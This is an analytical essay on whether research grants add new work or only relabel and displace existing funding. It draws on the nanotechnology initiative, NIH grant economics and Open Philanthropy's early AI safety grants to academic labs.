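Nanotechnology is the best-known case of scientists accusing one another of relabeling for money. The engineer Eric Drexler popularized the word in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which described molecular machines that would build almost anything atom by atom. In 2000 the US government launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative, with $270 million in its first year. Federal spending on the initiative came to about $20.9 billion between fiscal 2001 and 2015, according to *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, a 2015 report by the Congressional Research Service.

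The initiative defined nanotechnology very broadly, as understanding and controlling matter at sizes of roughly 1 to 100 nanometers, where materials can behave in unusual ways. Chemists, biologists and materials scientists had worked at that scale for years, and the Congressional Research Service notes that federal agencies had paid for such research for over a decade before the initiative began.

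By 2003 Drexler was complaining that "nanotechnology" had become "little more than a marketing term" and that scientists were applying it to work they had done for decades. *"Nano" a Gigantic Label*, a news item on Military.com, reported his complaint and a similar one from Mark Ratner, who had written an introduction to the subject. Ratner described researchers "dressing" up ordinary small-scale chemistry, biology and materials science. Congress had just set aside another $2.4 billion. In *Nanotechnology*, Drexler (2004) argued that the broad definition had let specialists in many fields borrow the excitement around molecular machines, and that leaders of the resulting coalition then tried to narrow the definition to exclude molecular machines.

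Counts of titles fit the complaint. Bennett and Sarewitz (2005), in *Too Little, Too Late?*, found that between 200 and 400 scientific papers a year had "nano" in their titles in the late 1980s. The number rose from 378 in 1990 to 1,677 in 1991 and reached 23,015 in 2003. NSF grants with "nano" in the title rose from a few dozen a year at most to almost 600. Bennett and Sarewitz, who study science policy, thought that some of this growth was almost certainly opportunistic relabeling, and that some was real because new instruments had made new kinds of research possible.

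The 1991 jump came nine years before the initiative. The NSF started its first program for nanoscale research that year, but the program's roughly $6 million can't have paid for the more than a thousand extra papers that appeared almost at once. Bennett and Sarewitz suggest that scientists were responding to federal funders' growing interest. If so, many of them changed their papers' titles in the hope of money well before most of it arrived.

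Richard Jones, a physicist who worked in nanotechnology and advised a national funding agency, gives a more sympathetic account in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* (2011). He agrees that the money gave existing fields a clear incentive to align themselves with nanotechnology, but adds that the physical sciences were already moving away from testing theories and toward making working devices, and the new label suited that change. He expected fields such as surface science and polymer physics to outlive nanotechnology, though it had already changed them. The calibration student who adds two months of new experiments is a similar case on a much smaller scale. Jones stresses that these are personal observations, not findings from a systematic study.

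In the harsher version of the story, chemists and materials scientists hijacked money meant for Drexler's machines. Adam Keiper wrote in The New Atlantis that none of the federal funding had gone to the kind of nanotechnology Drexler proposed. In *Feynman, Drexler, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, Jones called the hijacking story misleading at almost every point. He argued that Drexler had drawn the wrong lessons from biology in his designs, because physics in water at the nanoscale is quite different from the physics of ordinary machinery. If Jones was right, the government might have got less for its money by insisting on the original goal.

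Carneiro, Diurba and colleagues (2022) generalize from the nanotechnology case in *Snowmass '21 Community Engagement Frontier 6*, arguing that money for specific topics often goes to established researchers who rephrase their existing programs to get it. But they are particle physicists arguing for more untargeted funding, and they rely on a single popular book for nanotechnology, so they add little independent evidence.

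The nanotechnology case shows that a broad definition and a lot of money can lead scientists to relabel a great deal of existing research. It doesn't show how much of that research was additional. A chemist who added "nano" to a title in 2003 may have been doing the same experiments as before, or may have used the grant to buy a new microscope and change direction, and the title would be the same in either case. The comparison with AI safety is also imperfect because nanotechnology funding came from a large government program that distributed billions of dollars through many agencies, whereas Open Philanthropy chose a handful of professors, talked to them at length and could have refused any of them.

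Drexler's complaint about the definition is probably the more useful warning for safety funders. If most people in a field joined it by relabeling their existing work, they may eventually decide what the field is about. An estimate of how much additional safety research a grant produces in one lab would not include this harm.

### What a flood of money would do

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, debated a similar danger in 2023 when they considered what would happen if governments gave their field $100 billion a year.

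The pessimists expected a rush of projects that were only nominally connected to alignment and had no real use, and that would soon make up more than 90% of the field. Typical researchers have more influence than the best ones over which ideas spread and eventually who gets the grants, so the field's standards would drift away from what actually helps. Cancer research has survived a lot of poor work because clinical trials eventually show which treatments help patients. Alignment has no equally good test, so bad standards could last much longer.

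The optimists replied that more money and more secure jobs bring more people to a problem, and that we should assume so until there is strong evidence against it. Universities give clever people the time and freedom to follow their own judgment. France pays for many permanent posts in mathematics and has won a large share of the Fields Medals, the subject's best-known prize. One objection is that mathematicians can check a proof, whereas an alignment paper may contain valid mathematics that has nothing to do with real AI systems.

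Both sides could be right. If a field grows from 100 researchers to 1,000 while the share doing useful work falls from 50% to 10%, the number doing useful work doubles from 50 to 100, but they are harder to find and everyone else can outvote them. Whether the money did good then depends mostly on who awards the next grants.

The argument applies only weakly to the early safety grants. The four large awards to professors came to about $2.4 million a year, roughly 1/40,000 of the sum the researchers were debating, which was hardly enough to change the standards of machine learning. The optimists' reply doesn't fit these grants very well either, because the professors already had secure jobs, so any new people would have to be students or postdocs.

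### How Open Philanthropy guarded against poor research

Open Philanthropy knew that the word "nanotechnology" now often referred to largely unrelated work in materials science and device fabrication, because it had recorded this in its notes of a conversation with Drexler (Open Philanthropy, 2015). Muehlhauser (2017) also examined failures in molecular nanotechnology as part of a study for Open Philanthropy of how new fields grow. That study came out in April 2017, three months before Open Philanthropy announced the Montréal grant.

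The published case for the Montréal grant doesn't discuss relabeling, but it describes some protection against paying for irrelevant work. Technical advisors who reviewed Bengio's plans spoke highly of his abilities and thought parts of the agenda were quite likely to be valuable, though some had reservations about other parts. Open Philanthropy wasn't especially worried about these reservations, because it expected researchers in such a new field to disagree about which directions were promising. It planned to visit Montréal in the first few months and to keep discussing the agenda until it had to decide on renewal in 2020.

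Open Philanthropy left the agenda open because it wanted Bengio's students to explore their own ideas and talk to other safety researchers. A detailed list of projects would have tied them to what seemed sensible in 2017, and might even have encouraged relabeling, since the easiest projects to describe in detail are often the ones a lab has already begun. But an open agenda also lets a professor charge almost any suitable project to the grant, including one that another funder would have paid for.

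Open Philanthropy's main sanction was the threat not to renew the grant if half or more of the money went to unpromising directions. Bengio's share was $1.6 million, so he could spend nearly $800,000 on such work without triggering that sanction. Open Philanthropy would also decide on renewal only after the four years of the original grant were over. The threat could still have influenced Bengio's choices, because a lab that expects to need the money again has a reason to keep its funder happy.

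Review and renewal both tested whether the research was promising, but not whether the lab would have done it anyway, which needs evidence about the lab's other projects and funding. Open Philanthropy expected to consider the grant worthwhile if Bengio pursued exactly the projects he had already proposed. He may have thought of those projects only because a safety funder asked, so this isn't an admission that it was paying for existing work. But a lab with promising safety research already under way could have used the grant to fund that research, satisfied the advisors and won a renewal without starting anything new.

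## Freed budgets and displaced funders

When a lab charges existing safety research to a new grant, it frees the money that used to pay for that research. Some of this money is already in the lab, and the professor can move it to other projects, as the budget model assumes. But some never reaches the lab, because the professor applies for fewer grants or other funders decide the lab no longer needs their support. This loss is displacement, which economists often call crowding out.

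The best evidence on both effects comes from American biomedical research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds so many labs that economists can compare those that received its grants on time with those that received them late or narrowly missed getting them.

### What labs do when a grant runs late

The NIH's standard research grant, the R01, usually lasts four or five years, after which the lab has to apply to renew it. Sometimes the renewal arrives late, for instance because Congress hasn't passed a budget, and the project temporarily has no money of its own. *Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) used grant accounts from 31 universities to compare labs that waited more than 30 days for a renewal with labs that got theirs on time.

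In the two years around their grant's expiry, labs with only one R01 spent 33% less in the average month than labs without a delay, and 96% less in the worst month. Labs with several R01s kept their total spending stable. Tham takes this as a sign of "fungibility across research grants", meaning that when one grant stops, the professor pays for people and supplies from the others.

The same kind of delay has lasting effects on the people in a lab. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) followed lab members for five years after a grant expired. In labs with a single grant, a funding gap made members about 3 percentage points more likely to leave US employment, and graduate students and postdocs 6.1 points more likely. A gap had no effect in labs with several grants, and lab heads described moving salaries from one grant to another.

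Weaker projects were probably overrepresented among the labs that had to wait, because a lab that had to resubmit its renewal application was 12 percentage points more likely to have a funding gap. But Tham, Staudt and colleagues found that people in labs with and without gaps had followed similar paths until the grants expired, which makes it less likely that project quality explains the whole difference.

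A famous machine learning lab with five or six funders looks much more like the labs with several grants. If it had a student halfway through a safety project and no safety grant, it could probably keep paying the student with other money. When a safety grant arrives, it can also use the grant to pay that student and spend the freed money on other work.

Moving money to cover a gap is easier to justify than moving it to free up other funds, though. A professor who keeps a postdoc employed through a two-month delay is continuing a project that the NIH has already decided to fund, while one who moves three students onto a safety grant to free up a company gift has more of a choice and may decide against it. The NIH studies therefore show that a lab with several grants can shift its money, but not how often it does so when there is no gap to cover.

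They do support the idea that a safety grant adds more in a lab that has lost other funding, since a lab with only one award left may lose its students if that award ends.

### Applicants who just miss a grant

Jacob and Lefgren (2007), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, studied what happens when a researcher fails to get a grant. They began with all applications to the NIH from 1980 to 2000 for postdoctoral fellowships and for R01 grants, which averaged about $1.7 million. They dropped applications that reviewers hadn't scored and researchers with common names, whose papers are hard to tell from other people's. That left 54,742 R01 applications and 13,462 fellowship applications.

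Jacob and Lefgren compared applicants who just made the NIH's funding cutoff with those who just missed it. Comparing all winners with all losers would have exaggerated the effect of the money, because better researchers win more grants and would publish more in any case. Reviewers score each application, and the NIH mostly funds the best scores first until its budget runs out. Applicants on either side of the cutoff are very similar, so if those who just made it publish much more, the grant is the likely reason. Because officials sometimes funded applications out of order and many rejected applicants reapplied, Jacob and Lefgren estimated the effect from the sharp change in the chance of funding around the cutoff.

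An R01 led to about one extra paper over the next five years. Unsuccessful applicants published about 14 papers in that time, so the increase was only about 7%. A postdoctoral fellowship also added about one paper, but unsuccessful fellowship applicants published fewer than five, so the increase was about 20%.

The R01 estimate is imprecise. The cutoff comparison gave 0.85 extra papers, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.07 to 2.77, so the true effect could be zero or an increase of nearly 20%. Researchers who won because they scored just inside the cutoff had published less before they applied, so this comparison may understate the grant's effect. A simpler regression that controlled for scores and past work gave 1.18 papers, which Jacob and Lefgren regard as an upper bound.

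Jacob and Lefgren suggest that $1.7 million buys so little because losing applicants find money elsewhere. In their model, many funders look for the researchers who will make the best use of an extra dollar, and each funder knows what the others have given. A good researcher who misses one grant becomes a better prospect for the next funder, which makes up the difference. The grant then appears to have little effect because the researchers who missed it are funded too.

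To check this, Jacob and Lefgren looked at the acknowledgments in two papers by each of 500 researchers. The papers, published three to five years after the application, listed an average of 2.45 funding sources. Losers' papers were as likely as winners' to list at least one source, and the number of sources did not differ significantly. But direct evidence of displacement was slight. Winners received about $22,000 less from the NSF over the next five years, roughly 1% of the value of an R01. Biomedical researchers could also turn to other funders, so total displacement was probably larger.

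The results could also mean that an established lab gets little extra research out of extra money. Under either explanation, a rich lab's output depends very little on any one grant, but the effect of freed money differs. If unsuccessful applicants replace the money they didn't win, freed money is as productive as any other money in the lab. If extra money adds little research, freed money will add little too, whether or not the funder would have liked the results.

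The fellowship result supports the idea that a grant's effect depends on the recipient's other funding. A fellowship was probably a young researcher's main or only income, and it raised the chance of publishing anything by 11%. A professor with several grants depended much less on any one of them.

Some of this should carry over to machine learning. A star professor can replace a lost grant more easily than someone near the NIH's cutoff, so one grant may matter even less to a star's total output. R01s also seemed to have smaller effects in the physical sciences than in biology, perhaps because biologists depend more on expensive equipment. But the effect seemed larger for researchers under 45, so grants may have more effect when they go to younger professors such as Dragan, who was an assistant professor when the early grants began.

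There are two reasons not to apply the 7% directly to safety grants. First, Jacob and Lefgren's main result is about how many papers researchers published. If a grant leads three students to work on safety instead of video generation, it adds three students' worth of safety research even if the lab publishes no more papers than before. Second, their model assumes that funders want the same things, and they point out that a funder with unusual priorities is harder to replace. In 2017, a leading professor whom Open Philanthropy had turned down could probably have raised $334,400 a year for machine learning, but raising that much for AI safety would have been much harder.

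### Papers outside the funded project

If a lab moves money between projects, some of the research a grant pays for should appear in papers with no obvious connection to the grant. In *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*, Sattari, Bae and colleagues (2022) looked for such papers across 10,202 labs. They used payroll records from 72 US university campuses to find everyone who had worked on a professor's NIH grants, then counted all the biomedical papers those people wrote.

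For each extra $100,000 in NIH funding, the people connected with a lab published about 0.8 more papers, more than half of them in the third year after the money arrived. About 85% of the added papers didn't acknowledge the lab's NIH awards, and most didn't have the head of the lab as an author.

This helps explain why Jacob and Lefgren found such a small effect. At 0.8 papers per $100,000, an R01 of $1.7 million would lead to almost 14 extra papers, but only about two would acknowledge the grant. Jacob and Lefgren counted papers by the applicant, so they would have missed most of the rest. The two studies also make different comparisons, since a rejected applicant in Jacob and Lefgren's data could replace the R01 with money from elsewhere.

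Many of the unacknowledged papers have an innocent explanation. Students learn a technique on one project and use it on another, or leave and publish somewhere else. About 60% of the graduate students' papers in the data appeared after the lab had stopped paying them. Some acknowledgments are also missing because of reporting errors, which were common in older papers.

But postdocs' papers increased in the year before a lab's new funding arrived, which hints at fungibility. Sattari and colleagues think professors may have hired early, using money from one project to pay people for another. They treat this as tentative because their estimates for separate occupations were noisy. They also had no random variation in funding, so their main estimate could be too high if the NIH gave more money to labs that were about to become more productive anyway.

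The gains came mainly from the most research-intensive universities, and experienced professors seemed to benefit more. This gives some support to the idea that a rich lab can still do more with more money. But at these biomedical rates, a grant the size of Liang's would produce about 11 extra papers, and fewer than two would acknowledge it. The funder might not know whether the other nine were about safety.

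### Who gets the money a professor doesn't claim

A grant that adds little to the winner's lab can still add a lot to the field. Suppose one lab wins an NIH grant and so doesn't take a foundation grant it would otherwise have won. The foundation instead funds a similar lab that lost the NIH competition, and that lab hires two postdocs. An economist who compared the two labs would find that the NIH grant had almost no effect, because the loser got the foundation's money. But the postdocs have jobs because of the NIH grant. Jacob and Lefgren note that if the total supply of research money is fixed, the NIH may increase research overall without much affecting the applicants at its cutoff.

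Suppose a safety grant of $334,400 a year leads a professor to give up $200,000 a year from another source, and the lab's plans otherwise stay the same. It matters a great deal to the safety funder who gets that $200,000 instead.

| What the professor gives up | Who gets that money instead | Safety spending added in the lab | Safety spending added in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| An NSF award for a safety project | An NSF applicant who works on databases | $134,400 | $134,400 |
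| An award from a program that funds only safety | Another safety researcher | $134,400 | $334,400 |
| An NSF award for video generation | An NSF applicant who works on databases | $334,400 | $334,400 |

Total research spending rises by $334,400 in every row, so someone who cares about computer science in general should be equally happy with all three. In the first row, $200,000 of the safety grant in effect pays for research on databases. In the second row, the lab's additionality is only 40%, but the field gets the full benefit as long as the next safety researcher's project is about as good.

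Funders should therefore worry less about displacement within the safety field than about displacement of general science funding. Displacement within the field is also more likely now than it was in 2017. The UK's Alignment Project turned away most of its applicants, so if a professor with a large private grant doesn't apply, many others could use the money. When Open Philanthropy made its early grants, there were few such programs, so the money a professor gave up was more likely to go to a different subject.

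Other funders sometimes give more when federal funding increases. *Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R&D* estimated that each extra federal dollar for life sciences brought US universities another $0.33 from private, state and local sources. *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding* (Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman, 2016) also found that federal money attracted support from other funders, though the effect varied between fields.

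One reason may be that a grant is a sign of quality. A foundation that knows little about a professor may be reassured that an expert committee chose to fund the work. The life sciences study found evidence for this at less prominent institutions, such as universities that don't grant PhDs. Funders are very unlikely to have needed such reassurance about Bengio or Russell. A grant to Bengio might still have persuaded another funder that AI safety was a serious subject, which was one of Open Philanthropy's aims.

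*Research grants crowding out and crowding in donations to higher education*, by Gannaway, Heutel and Price, examines every private donation to a large public university from 1938 to 2012. NSF grants to the university increased the number of donations but reduced their average size, while other federal research funding had neither effect. This is weak evidence about how a company would treat a professor who had just won a safety grant, because most of the donations were gifts to the whole university from people who may have known nothing about a particular lab.

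Almost all of this research starts with a change in government money, whereas a safety grant is private money that might change government funding. In Heutel's model in *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, the government can also cut its support when private donations rise. An NSF panel could likewise decide that a lab with a large private grant needs NSF money less. But it might equally think that a lab with a well-paid team is more likely to finish the project.

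The current state of federal funding probably makes displacement less of a problem for most professors. Many scientists are courting foundations and companies because federal money has become so unreliable, and others are shrinking their teams, according to The Wall Street Journal (2026). Scientists in that position are unlikely to apply for fewer grants after winning one. Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* quotes a physicist who says private foundations can't make up for lost federal support. Machine learning professors are somewhat better off, because the same article describes AI as one of the administration's favored subjects. An AI lab may therefore still have federal grants it could pass up, even when a physics lab doesn't.

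### How much the Montréal lab could use

Open Philanthropy knew that Bengio's institute already had plenty of money, and thought the institute's ability to use more was "somewhat limited". To decide on an amount, it considered room for more funding, meaning how much extra money a recipient could use productively for the stated purpose. Bengio said the lab could use another $400,000 a year for AI safety research, and Open Philanthropy gave the full amount for four years. Pineau and Precup estimated that they could use $200,000 a year between them, and also got the full amount.

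This protects well against waste, since a lab that can find only four suitable students shouldn't get enough money for ten. Bengio's answer is also more believable because he named a limit at all, when he had an obvious reason to name a higher figure.

But the amount a lab could use productively may include research it would have done anyway. Suppose Bengio's lab could do at most $400,000 of safety research a year and would have paid for $100,000 of it from other funds. A $400,000 grant would then pay for $300,000 of additional research, or 75% of the grant. If the lab had room for $500,000 and Bengio subtracted the $100,000 before he answered, the whole grant would be additional, provided that the lab kept spending its own $100,000 on safety. The word "additional" in Open Philanthropy's account suggests that Bengio may have subtracted existing spending. However, the account doesn't say how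 much the lab was already spending on safety, and the terms it describes didn't require the lab to maintain that spending.

The lab's limited capacity could make the freed money less of a problem. If Bengio had little time to supervise more people on any subject, $100,000 of freed money wouldn't have produced much extra research outside safety. In a 2023 discussion of their field's finances, one alignment researcher had heard of safety professors with willing donors but no good way to spend the money, and another guessed that these professors had no time for more students.

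Open Philanthropy covered the whole $400,000, so it also left no obvious room for other funders. Another safety funder who took Bengio's estimate seriously would have had good reason to give its money to a different lab. This displacement would have been harmless, since the money would still have gone to safety research.

### Whether the Berkeley center would have started anyway

The case for Russell's center was different, and in one way stronger. Open Philanthropy listed Russell's other funding, understood that most of it was already committed or soon would be, and concluded that Russell wouldn't announce such a center without substantial new money. It knew of no other funder likely to provide that money soon. It also thought long-term support would help Russell recruit.

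Open Philanthropy's five-year grant was for $5.56 million. If Russell had spent all of the listed Future of Life Institute and DARPA money during those years, along with half of the ten-year Leverhulme award, the total would have been about $1.37 million. Even if all of that money would otherwise have gone to safety and Russell had moved it all to other research, safety spending would still have risen by about $4.19 million, or 75% of the grant. In practice, the other funders' conditions would have prevented most of that shift.

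This calculation leaves out the center's seven other senior researchers, whose own grants Open Philanthropy didn't list. They already had labs and may have had plenty of flexible money. If one of them was already paying a student to work on how machines could learn human values, a center grant could have paid the student's stipend instead.

Russell's interest in the subject also makes it less clear how much research the grant added. Open Philanthropy thought Russell was more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. Someone that committed would certainly have done some safety research without a center. It is therefore more plausible that the center depended on the grant than that Russell's research did.

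The pending NSF application is the most obvious weakness in the argument. If the NSF had approved it, a center might have started without Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy chose not to wait because the NSF's decision was months away and competition for these awards was fierce.

That was probably reasonable, though the center's size justifies it better than the odds do. Russell thought the center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy's grant averaged $1.11 million a year, and the NSF award would have added another $0.7 million to $1 million. With both, the center would still have had room to grow, so the NSF's money wouldn't have made the private grant redundant. In Montréal, by contrast, Open Philanthropy filled the whole funding gap that the professors described.

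Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50% chance that in two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one technical advisor. Its own grant, averaged per year, would cover little more than half of that spending. So it saw at least a 50% chance that other money would supplement its grant, which is the opposite of displacement. But some of that money might have come from grants the center's members would have won anyway, and moving those grants into the center would increase its budget without adding research.

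### What freed money buys

A machine learning professor with an extra $100,000 of flexible money will usually spend it on more machine learning research. The money might pay for a student, a few months of a postdoc or time on rented GPUs. Some of this work will be harmless or useful, such as better tools for reading medical scans, but some will be capabilities research that a safety funder may consider harmful.

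The harm from extra capabilities research depends on whether someone else would have done the same work. If a student finds a faster way to train a model and a company would have found it three months later, the harm is small. The benefit of safety research depends on this too, but companies have stronger commercial reasons to pay for capabilities, so a typical university capabilities project is more likely than a safety project to duplicate work that would soon have been done anyway. An original capabilities idea that companies would have missed for years is much worse from this funder's point of view, and famous labs are the most likely to produce one.

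Freed money can also pay for training researchers. One of Open Philanthropy's main reasons for choosing Bengio was that many of the most talented machine learning researchers spent time in his lab before moving to other universities or companies. Suppose the grant takes over a safety student's stipend, and the lab uses the freed money to hire someone to work on translation. That person may leave after five years to build more powerful models at a company, or may share an office with the safety students, become interested and start working on safety too. In a lab that trains this many future leaders, the translation hire could affect AI safety more in the long run than any paper the grant paid for.

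The source of a lab's money may affect what the lab does with it. *Money for Something* (Funk, Glennon and colleagues, 2019) studied research groups at 26 major US institutions, some with a "braided" mix of federal and other funds. Groups with mixed funding were more likely to patent and less likely to publish than groups with only federal money. Groups also tended to rely less on graduate students and postdocs as their non-federal spending grew. So if a safety grant leads a professor to pass up a federal award and rely more on companies, the rest of the lab might shift toward commercial work. These findings are correlations, though, and companies may just be choosing labs that already do commercial work.

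The professor could also save the money. Unrestricted gifts often have no spending deadline, and a scientist's income can swing widely from year to year, which The Good Science Project describes as a huge problem for hiring and planning. If a federal award ends early, the savings can keep students in the lab who would otherwise have left, including the safety students. Saving may be one of the best uses of freed money in 2026, though it would have seemed rather dull in 2017.

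### Paying for computing

A funder might try to avoid fungibility by paying for something the lab couldn't otherwise afford. In May 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,587,634 over three years for the lab of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, to buy computing for AI safety research. The award followed earlier support in 2022. Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's advice, lists the award in *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025).

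The grant is worth about $863,000 a year, more than two and a half times as much as Liang's. The average lab in Sattari and colleagues' biomedical data spent about $41,000 a year from its grants on all purchases. Few funders of academic research would pay a computing bill this large for one lab, so the grant probably has little existing funding to replace.

If the lab would have spent $150,000 a year of flexible money on computing for safety research, the grant frees that money for other uses, but the lab's computing budget for safety still rises by about $713,000, or 83% of the grant. A grant of the same size for students' stipends would probably increase safety spending by less, because other grants and fellowships usually cover stipends.

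Some evidence suggests that equipment is not always the neglected item. A university administrator told Tham that it was generally harder to get a university's own money for staff than for other costs, so a lab in a funding gap might find it easier to get money for GPUs than for postdocs. But the administrator was talking about keeping ordinary biomedical labs running, and a university that will pay to replace a broken freezer may not pay for hundreds of thousands of dollars of GPU time every year.

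More computing doesn't necessarily lead to more safety research. If students would have studied the same question on a small model, the grant adds only what they learn from the larger one. That could be the most valuable part of the project, because some dangerous behavior may appear only in more capable systems, or it could be very little, if the large experiment only confirms the small one. A lab whose professor has no time for more students also can't use unlimited computing well.

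GPUs are also easy to redirect. A student paid to work on safety has one thesis, but a machine used to test whether a model will deceive its users can be used to train an image generator that night. Steinhardt's grant is for research related to AI safety, and the lab could keep records of what it runs. But even perfect records wouldn't show whether the grant had freed older machines for other work.

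Computing grants therefore work best in labs where most people already study safety. Any machines the grant frees will mostly run more safety experiments, and the lab is unlikely to have another funder willing to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars a year on computing. In a lab with two safety students and twenty others, the same grant could give the two students far more computing than they can use and free their old machines for the other twenty.

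## Whether money changes what senior researchers study

A safety grant adds the most safety research when a professor uses it for work the lab would otherwise have ignored. But a professor whose current work already fits the terms can relabel it, and one who already has safety students can move them onto the grant. If the professor does neither, somebody in the lab has to change subject. Economists have tried to measure how much money it takes to get researchers to do that, mostly in biomedicine, and their estimates are large.

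### The costs of changing subject

A professor who has spent fifteen years on image recognition knows which ideas have already failed and which published results to distrust. Much of this knowledge is useless in a new subject, where a good second-year student may know more. The professor also loses some reputation, since invitations and strong student applicants come because of the old work. Economists call such losses switching costs. Students halfway through a thesis can't change subjects, so the professor has to supervise work in both until they graduate.

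Reviewers also make it harder for professors to change subjects. Successful applicants interviewed for *How scientists interpret and address funding criteria* felt that reviewers wanted a great deal of preliminary evidence, and one said that "you practically have to have half the grant done" before winning it. A professor can't supply that evidence for a new subject. This obstacle was probably small for Liang, because Open Philanthropy asked for a description of the problems, why they mattered and how Liang might make progress on them.

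Whole funding programs also seem slow to move into new subjects. *Collaboration, Integration, and Thematic Exploration in European Framework Programmes* (2026) maps EU-funded projects by subject. New projects cluster near existing themes much more than they would if researchers chose directions independently, and most of the expansion into new themes came in the earlier programs.

### What it costs to move a biomedical scientist

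Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated switching costs from how scientists respond to calls from the NIH. Most NIH applicants largely choose their own topics and apply in open competitions. The agency also issues targeted calls, which set money aside for research on a stated subject. NIH staff told Myers that they used these calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency had no active grants. A safety funder does something fairly similar when it tries to interest machine learning professors in a neglected topic.

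Myers needed a measure of how far each call was from a scientist's past work, and used an algorithm designed to find related medical articles. It compares the topics in two documents, a and b:

similarity(a, b) = sum over all topics j of w(j, a) × w(j, b), where w(j, x) = λ(j, x) × √(1/f(j))

Here λ(j, x) is higher when topic j appears often in document x, and f(j) is how common the topic is across all documents. Each of the two weights contains √(1/f), so their product contains 1/f. A shared topic with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 therefore counts 100 times as much as one with a frequency of 1 in 100. Two papers that often mention the same rare virus score much higher than two papers that both mention cells.

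Myers then examined which scientists applied to which calls, across about 20 million scientist-call pairs. On average, 5.5 scientists in 10,000 applied to a given call. Myers modeled each decision using the call's similarity to the scientist's past papers, the total money on offer and the number of rivals the scientist could expect. More money attracts more applicants, which deters some scientists, so a model that left out rivals would underestimate how much scientists respond to money. Applicants' expectations can't be observed, so Myers first estimated the number of rivals by predicting every scientist's chance of applying to a call and adding up those chances.

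In one version of the model, increasing the pot of money by one standard deviation drew about 4 more applicants per 10,000 scientists, while increasing the call's similarity to their past work by one standard deviation drew about 17.5 more. Scientists whose past work was most similar to the call were by far the most likely to apply. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A targeted call therefore mostly attracts people who were already doing very similar work.

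The elasticity in the title is the percentage change in similarity that a 1% change in expected funding can cause. Myers (2024), in the lecture slides *The Economics of Science*, puts it at about 0.1, so 10% more money changes similarity by about 1%. A scientist needs about four times the expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to past work. Myers illustrates this difference, which most outsiders would hardly notice, with a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys and might test a dengue vaccine in monkeys next. With four times the funding, the scientist would be equally happy to work on a vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, also in monkeys.

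The 2018 working paper expressed this as "an extra $1 million per year", according to the abstract quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *The elasticity of science*. Myers gives no dollar figure in the published article's abstract and writes only that a small change requires "a substantial amount of funding in expectation". The article's appendix keeps the fourfold ratio, so the ratio is safer to rely on than the $1 million figure.

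Myers also used a second method to estimate how reluctant scientists are to change direction. If they had no reluctance, they would apply to any targeted call with a higher expected payoff than the open competitions until the payoffs were equal. But targeted applications were more likely to win, and the awards were larger. When the same scientist won both kinds, the targeted award was about 22% larger in its first year. The remaining premium indicates how much scientists dislike changing direction, provided that nothing else about the calls puts them off. However, the NIH aimed the calls at neglected areas, so some of the premium may reflect dull or unpromising subjects.

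### Whether the change lasts and is worth having

Targeted money might still be worth its extra cost if it attracts better scientists. The 2018 abstract described the costs and benefits of targeted and open research as "quite similar". But by 2020 Myers had concluded that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, and that this might more than offset the extra cost. The two groups of applicants had similar earlier records, with an average of about 17 papers as first or last author, the positions that usually go to the main researcher and the head of the lab. After the funding decision, applicants to targeted calls published 10.3 such papers on average, compared with 9.0 for applicants to open competitions.

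There is less agreement on whether scientists return to their old subjects when the money ends. Myers says on a slide that the redirections persist and that targeted funding significantly changed winners' trajectories. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) cites Myers's article, along with two later studies, as evidence that shifts away from familiar areas are temporary. The published results follow scientists for five years after the award decision, so both readings could be right if the change lasts longer than the grant but less than a decade.

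*Specialisation and experience* also warns that such shifts could produce research with less impact, and favors funding people who already work on the subject. That advice conflicts with a funder's wish to pay for something new. Suppose 90% of a grant to a newcomer pays for additional safety research, compared with 40% of a grant to an expert, but the newcomer's research is worth half as much per dollar. Leaving aside whatever the freed money buys, each dollar given to the newcomer adds as much value as 45 cents of expert research, while each dollar given to the expert adds 40 cents' worth. If the newcomer's research were worth 40% as much as the expert's, the expert's grant would add more. A funder therefore needs to know how good the research will be as well as how much of it is additional.

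### Biomedical prices and machine learning professors

Liang's grant was $334,400 a year, about a third of the extra $1 million in the 2018 working paper. Taken literally, the paper's figure means the grant was much too small to buy even one modest change in research direction.

The comparison is less discouraging when we consider the odds of winning. Myers measured *expected* funding, the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of getting it. Suppose Liang could have applied for a federal grant of $334,400 a year on a favorite topic, with a one-in-five chance of success. The expected value would be $66,880 a year. A safety grant of the same size that is almost certain to arrive is worth about five times as much, which is more than the fourfold increase Myers estimated. Liang's award wasn't certain when the discussions began, but a professor whom a funder has approached and paid to talk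 has far better odds than someone who answers an NIH call.

Liang's existing work may also have been close to the proposed research. Liang was known for research on language, and one of the four proposed topics was using natural language to tell AI systems what to do. The other three were mainstream topics such as robustness. The professors who will take up safety research for the least money are those whose work was already closest to it, so a low price suggests that less of the research is additional. Someone who already studies adversarial attacks on image classifiers might need little encouragement to study attacks on a chatbot's safeguards, and might well have done so without a grant. It would take much more money to persuade someone who works on video generation, but nearly all of the resulting safety research would be additional.

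Changing topics is probably easier in machine learning than in biomedicine. A single piece of biomedical equipment routinely costs more than $100,000, according to Myers, and may be useless for studying a different disease. A lab's GPUs are still useful when the subject changes. Machine learning projects are also shorter. A publishable result in biology can take an entire doctorate, whereas AI experiments are quick, according to Transformer. A professor can therefore try a safety project for six months and drop it if it goes badly.

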